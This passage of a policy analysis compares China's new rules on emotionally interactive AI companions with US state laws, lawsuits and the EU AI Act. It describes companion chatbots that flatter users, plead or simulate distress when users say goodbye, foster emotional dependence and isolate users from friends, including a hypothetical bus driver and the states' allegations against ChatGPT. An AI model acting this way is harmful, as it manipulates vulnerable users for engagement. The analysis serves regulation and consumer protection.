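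The Measures cover robots that offer sustained emotional interaction, just as they cover apps. In *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关*, Zhao Li (2026) reports that one maker had taken more than 13,000 orders for a lifelike humanoid before its launch event in late June ended. Duan and colleagues do not think a body necessarily makes people more attached, because text and voice leave more to the imagination and today's robots still look and move unlike people. But robots bring new dangers, since they can hit someone, and their cameras and microphones can record a whole household, including visitors who never agreed to be recorded.

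The industry ministry has published a framework of standards for humanoid robots that covers everything from components to safety and ethics. On July 4 an industry group appealed to makers of companion robots to guard against ethical and safety risks. Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed by Zhao, thinks the existing laws still need more detailed standards to support them. He wants makers to fit an emergency stop and a clear signal when a camera or microphone is on, and to process data inside the robot where possible. He also objects to advertisements that promise to "cure loneliness", a claim no maker can prove.

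### How standards turn duties into tests

Chinese regulators often write a general duty and leave the details to technical standards. For generative AI, the duty was to uphold socialist core values, and TC260, the CAC's technical standards group, published the tests several months later, as Singer and Sheehan explain. A company could then ask its model a set of questions, count the unacceptable answers and show the result to a regulator.

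The standard for the labeling rules was ready in advance and took effect on the same day as the rules. The Measures, however, took effect on July 15 without one. TC260 had asked for proposals for a companion standard by February 2026, but in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026), Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute was still describing supporting standards on July 15 as work for the next stage.

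AI safety was the main theme of TC260's spring meeting in Zhuhai, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). In April, the committee released draft ethics guidelines for AI applications, with comments due by April 26 (Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026)). On June 17, it released a draft national standard on AI applications involving minors, with comments due by August 16 (USITO's *TC260's Five National Standards for Public Comments* (2026)). Both drafts could help companion providers, but neither is specifically about companions.

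The delay may be partly because emotional dependence is harder to test for than a banned political statement, which a tester can find in a single reply. Ma traces a companion's influence to its designed personality, the strength and timing of its emotional responses, and its growing memory of the user's weak points. Ma also asks which company a standard should address. The flattery might come from the model the startup rents, while the startup itself built the memory that makes the flattery so effective.

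Even the phrase "emotional interaction" needs a test. Singer and Sheehan describe one by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, who wrote about the draft Measures. He proposed three criteria:

1. The system can recognize emotions, and this function is switched on.
2. What it recognizes affects its replies.
3. It has a "structured empathetic style".

A conversation that meets any two would count as emotional interaction. This is more precise than Article 2, but it could produce odd results. A math tutor that hears frustration in a girl's voice and slows down would meet the first two criteria without offering any comfort, while a romantic character with no separate emotion detector might meet only the third and so not count. If any language model that answers "I've been crying all day" sensibly is recognizing emotion, as a regulator could argue, then nearly every chatbot would meet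 the first two criteria and the test would exclude very little. The final Measures also require the interaction to be "sustained", which Hong's test does not measure.

Singer and Sheehan see a risk in pairing regulations with standards. Standards can be more technically sophisticated than regulations and easier to revise, but companies can also end up with a vague rule and an overly rigid checklist.

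### Have regulators moved on to relationships?

Chen Zihan argued in Legal Daily in November 2026 that the Measures begin a third stage of Chinese AI regulation. The first stage governed AI's ingredients, such as data, algorithms and networks, through the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The second governed content, including how platforms distribute it, how people fake it and how others can recognize it. The third governs relationships between people and machines.

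Chen thinks this extends the law into private conversations, whereas earlier rules mostly dealt with publicly circulating information. It also requires companies to step in during the conversation instead of only paying for harm afterward. She justifies this by distinguishing a voluntary choice from an autonomous one. A man may open the app every night of his own free will, but if the app has weakened his ability to stop, his consent means less. For adults, though, she thinks the law should rely mainly on reminders, controls and an easy exit, and should not force them to leave.

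The text's prohibitions support her view best. The rules against damaging someone's real relationships and against making the replacement of social contact a goal are not about particular content. The duty to let users leave is not about content either, since it would apply even if everything the character said was harmless.

But regulators seem to have added relationships to their older concerns without dropping any, and those concerns still take up much of the Measures. Most of Article 8 is about content, and other articles cover training data, chat records and algorithm filing. The stages are also less distinct than Chen suggests, because the 2022 algorithm rules already limited children's hours and restricted how companies could exploit what they knew about a customer. The virtual human draft, which came out a week before the final Measures, is largely about identity and labels.

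The phrase "relationships between people and machines" could also mislead readers about what the law protects. Article 8 protects the user's real relationships with friends, family and other people. The Measures treat the bond with an AI partner mainly as a source of risk. Chen's limit on forcing adults to leave applies to the state, not to companies that shut down their characters.

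## Companion chatbot laws in the United States and Europe

American states regulate AI companions mainly to prevent suicide and protect children. The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions, but its AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, and Italy has used data protection law against the companion app Replika. None of these rules protects adults from emotional dependence as directly as the over-catering clause in Article 8 of the Measures.

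### New York and California go first

New York's companion law has applied since November 5, 2025, and covers users of every age. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a company must tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The opening notice is required at most once a day. The company must also make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

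The law defines a companion narrowly, as a system designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A company could argue that a boyfriend character is not a companion if it asks about the user's feelings only after she brings them up.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, has a wider definition. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant like ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, because people use it for much more than work. Article 2 of the Measures is less clear about such assistants.

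SB 243 requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The company must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, whatever the user's age. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also send a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

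### Stricter rules for children in 2027

Oregon and Washington passed companion laws in March 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from answering a minor's goodbye with simulated loneliness or distress, the behavior De Freitas and colleagues looked for in their farewell tests. Companies must also prevent companions from offering minors rewards meant to keep them talking, and from simulating romantic interest in them or emotional dependence on them. The Measures, by contrast, address users who become dependent on the companion.

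Washington's law bars manipulative techniques designed to make minors emotionally dependent or isolate them from support, according to a summary by BillTrack50. Companies must notify all users that the chatbot is AI at the start of a chat and every three hours, and their self-harm plans must cover eating disorders, according to PolicyRisk's *Washington HB 2225*. *Washington Gov. Ferguson Signs HB 2225 Requiring AI Companion Chatbot Disclosures*, a news summary, gives the interval for minors as one hour.

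California and New York then went further. On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. The law's main requirements apply from July 1, 2027. By default, children will be limited to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day, and will receive no notifications. Chatbots will also keep no memory between conversations by default, though this rule is looser from age 16. Only a parent will be able to change these settings.

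The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, praising the child excessively, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. California will therefore treat emotional dependence as a risk in itself, but only for people under 18.

Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text gives companies a choice. If the threat is credible and imminent, the company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. Article 14 of the Measures has no such exception, even for a girl whose distress is about her father.

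SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The bill sets no separate date for the deletion, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for new California laws. If so, California will not require break reminders for minors until July.

New York's governor signed a second law on October 28, 2026, effective January 1. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from offering minors 12 "unsafe" features. The law applies to almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, which closes the gap in the 2025 definition. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has human emotions, flatter the minor, or imply that the two have a personal relationship.

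This is stricter than China's ban, which still allows a 16-year-old to have a virtual friend. New York also forbids a chatbot to imply that it has a professional relationship with a minor or is an authority figure, so a character called "Teacher Li" could be illegal even if it only teaches fractions. A chatbot also may not use personal matters that a minor mentioned in an earlier session. If difficulty with fractions counts as personal, a tutoring chatbot could not use that information in later lessons.

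Both new laws could affect adults too. New York lets a company offer the 12 features to adults only after checking their age, and the company must provide an age check that doesn't require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous. In California, a company that does not determine users' ages must give everyone the children's protections. An adult on such an app could lose an AI boyfriend, or be cut off after an hour, although neither legislature banned AI partners for adults.

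### A federal inquiry and eight state lawsuits

The United States has no federal law on companion chatbots. In October 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states not to regulate it. Even so, 12 states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

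The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children and teenagers. Nearly a year later, Just Security reported that the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or any enforcement action.

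States can also use older laws. On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

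The states rely on general consumer protection law, which covers adults as well as children. If a court accepted that building a chatbot to exploit trust is an unfair or deceptive practice, a state might be able to act on adults' dependence without a companion law. But the suits also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged violence and self-harm, so the states could win without a court deciding whether dependence alone is enough.

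### The EU AI Act and Italy's fine for Replika

Two bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which have applied since February 2025, are relevant to AI companions. One covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The other covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both apply only if the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

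Starting on August 2, 2026, the Act also requires companion providers to disclose that their chatbots are not human, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Providers need not do so where this is already obvious, and the Act sets no interval for repeating the notice.

The best-known European action against a companion app used data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's American maker, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and Replika's lack of an age check. In 2025 it fined Luka 5 million euros because the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data and lacked an adequate privacy notice and an effective way to verify ages.

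Dependence was part of the concern, but not the legal violation. Luka removed Replika's erotic role-play in the same month as the 2023 order. The timing doesn't prove that the order caused the removal, but the case resembles what happened in China, where a company under pressure over minors changed a service that adults were allowed to use.

### The rules side by side

The table includes laws that legislatures have passed but that take effect in 2027.

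| | China | New York | California | Oregon and Washington | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | AI that simulates a person and offers sustained emotional interaction | Companions; almost any chatbot under the 2027 rules for minors | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Chatbots that sustain a relationship | AI systems in general |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives; a minor mode | Twelve banned features from January 2027 | Time limits and no simulated romance from July 2027 | No manipulation to keep them talking | No harmful exploitation of their age |
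| Adults' dependence | Services may not foster it | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Only through the bans on manipulation and exploitation |
| Reminders | Every two hours for everyone | Every three hours for everyone | Every three hours for known minors, until SB 1119 replaces the rule | Oregon: every three hours for minors. Washington: every three hours, or hourly for minors | A notice that it is AI, with no set interval |
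| Self-harm | Intervene and call a guardian or emergency contact | Detect it and refer the user to help | Prevent harmful content and refer the user to help | Detect it and refer the user to help | No specific duty |
| Checks before launch | Safety assessment, filed with the regulator | None by officials | A company's own assessment of risks to children, from July 2027 | None by officials | None specific to companions |
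| Who enforces | The CAC and other agencies | Attorney general | Injured users, and prosecutors under SB 1119 | Users; in Washington, the state as well | Mainly national authorities |

### Supervision or lawsuits

China relies mostly on officials to supervise a service from its launch, mainly through safety assessments and yearly reviews. The Measures don't require official approval before an app opens, but regulators know that the app exists and can order changes before anyone proves that it has harmed a user.

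Under the state laws already in force, an American company can launch a companion chatbot without telling any regulator. A court decides whether the company broke the law after an attorney general or an injured user sues. In Oregon only users can sue, because the law gives the attorney general no enforcement role, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. In Washington a court can triple a user's actual damages but cannot award a fixed minimum sum, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains.

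The drawback is that somebody usually has to get hurt first, then find a lawyer and show that the chatbot was responsible. The threat of a lawsuit can still change how a company behaves beforehand, because the potential damages are much larger than China's fines. If 2,000 teenagers in Oregon each proved an injury from one guilt-inducing goodbye, the company would owe at least $2 million, while the maximum fine under the Measures is about $30,000. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which might show that it tested a pleading character and kept it because users stayed longer. A Chinese regulator might never learn this from the company's own report.

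SB 1119 narrows this difference. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion in California. Independent auditors must then check its compliance, with the first audits of existing companions due by January 2029. China's safety assessment does not require an outside auditor. However, California exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including most companion startups, from the audits until 2032.

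### An adult who never mentions self-harm

Suppose a 50-year-old bus driver talks to an AI girlfriend for four hours every evening. He knows it is software, and self-harm never comes up. The chatbot tells him that his friends don't deserve him and pleads with him to stay whenever he says good night. After a year, he has stopped seeing his friends and turns down shifts that would interrupt their evening conversations.

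In China, his case fits the over-catering clause even on the strict reading, because the service has flattered him, made him dependent and damaged his real relationships. The company must also give him the two-hour reminders, and the pleading probably violates Article 19's rule on letting users leave. Regulators could order the company to fix the product, and could close the service if it refused, but only if someone noticed his case first.

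In California, the same company has probably not violated SB 243. The driver knows he is talking to a machine, so the company owes him no disclosure. It has a self-harm protocol, but that has never applied to him, and the break reminders are only for known minors. He could try a claim under general consumer or product liability law, but he would have to persuade a court that an affectionate product was unfair or defective. Oregon's new law would require reasonable measures against the pleading if he lived there and were 17, but it doesn't give him that protection at 50.

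In the EU, a regulator would have to show that the pleading was a manipulative technique that impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. Losing his friends and part of his income might qualify. The ban on exploiting vulnerability would be harder to apply, because loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities it lists. The regulator could argue that his isolation is a "specific social situation", although the Act's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The regulator's case would be stronger if he had severe depression that counted as a disability.

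An article in Just Security argues that American law misses part of the problem for users like the driver. It proposes that the United States treat emotional dependence as a separate risk for people of all ages, ideally through a federal law. Companies would have to design products to avoid it, and regulators could order changes and impose penalties before the harm builds up. The article does not recommend copying the Measures, because American politics, institutions and attitudes to speech are too different from China's.

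Just Security points out that a product can harm people by making them dependent even if none of its responses are dangerous. It also argues that the need isn't limited to teenagers, citing a survey in which a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year. The survey shows how many people might want a companion, but it doesn't measure how many would be harmed by one. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots made people more attached, which is better support for treating dependence as a design risk.

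### Could a dependence rule be clear enough?

Lawyers already complain that the narrower American laws are vague. JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* warns that businesses could trigger Oregon's law by accident because it leaves terms undefined. IAPP's *A view from DC* makes a similar point about companies that use a friendly chatbot to build brand loyalty. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that New York's second law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A general ban on fostering dependence would be even harder to apply, as Chinese companies have found.

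Just Security accepts that "one person's harmless comfort is another's dependency" but rightly replies that a risk can be real even if it is hard to define. Companies still need to know what they may build, so banning particular conduct would be a better reply. Lawmakers could extend Oregon's rule on goodbyes to adults with hardly any change of wording, and a tester could check compliance in an afternoon. Lawmakers could do the same for gifts that a user must supposedly buy to keep the relationship going, which SB 1119 covers for children. These rules would help the bus driver when he tries to log off, but not someone who became dependent on a companion that was merely kind, patient and always available.

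Free speech is a more serious obstacle to companion chatbot rules in the United States than in China. A rule against excessive flattery restricts what a character may say to an adult who may have asked for flattery. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, and adults have a stronger right than children to choose their own fiction. Supporters of such rules can reply that courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in the Setzer family's case against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that it was. Supporters can also argue that they want to regulate product design, such as notifications, prices and how easily a user can leave.

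The design argument works well for a button that doesn't close the app, but less well for a character who is too agreeable, because the character's agreement consists of words. An American version of the over-catering clause would therefore be much more likely to fail in court than a rule on notifications or purchases. Even Oregon's rule on goodbyes restricts words, so extending it to adults could bring a legal challenge, though a narrow rule against pressuring people who want to leave would be easier to defend.

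The closures on Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao support the objection that broad rules lead to blunt compliance. Just Security acknowledges this and notes that users may move to smaller apps that are slower to comply. The reply is that lawmakers can reduce the risk with precise duties, a longer transition and a requirement to wind services down gradually. The Measures took effect 96 days after regulators issued them, with no technical standards for companions in place. California has given companies almost ten months to prepare for the main duties in SB 1119.

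New York has given companies only 65 days to comply with its second law. A company that can't build a reliable age check by January 1 may find it cheaper to switch off memory and personas for everyone in the state. Adults in New York could then lose their companions, much as adults in China did.
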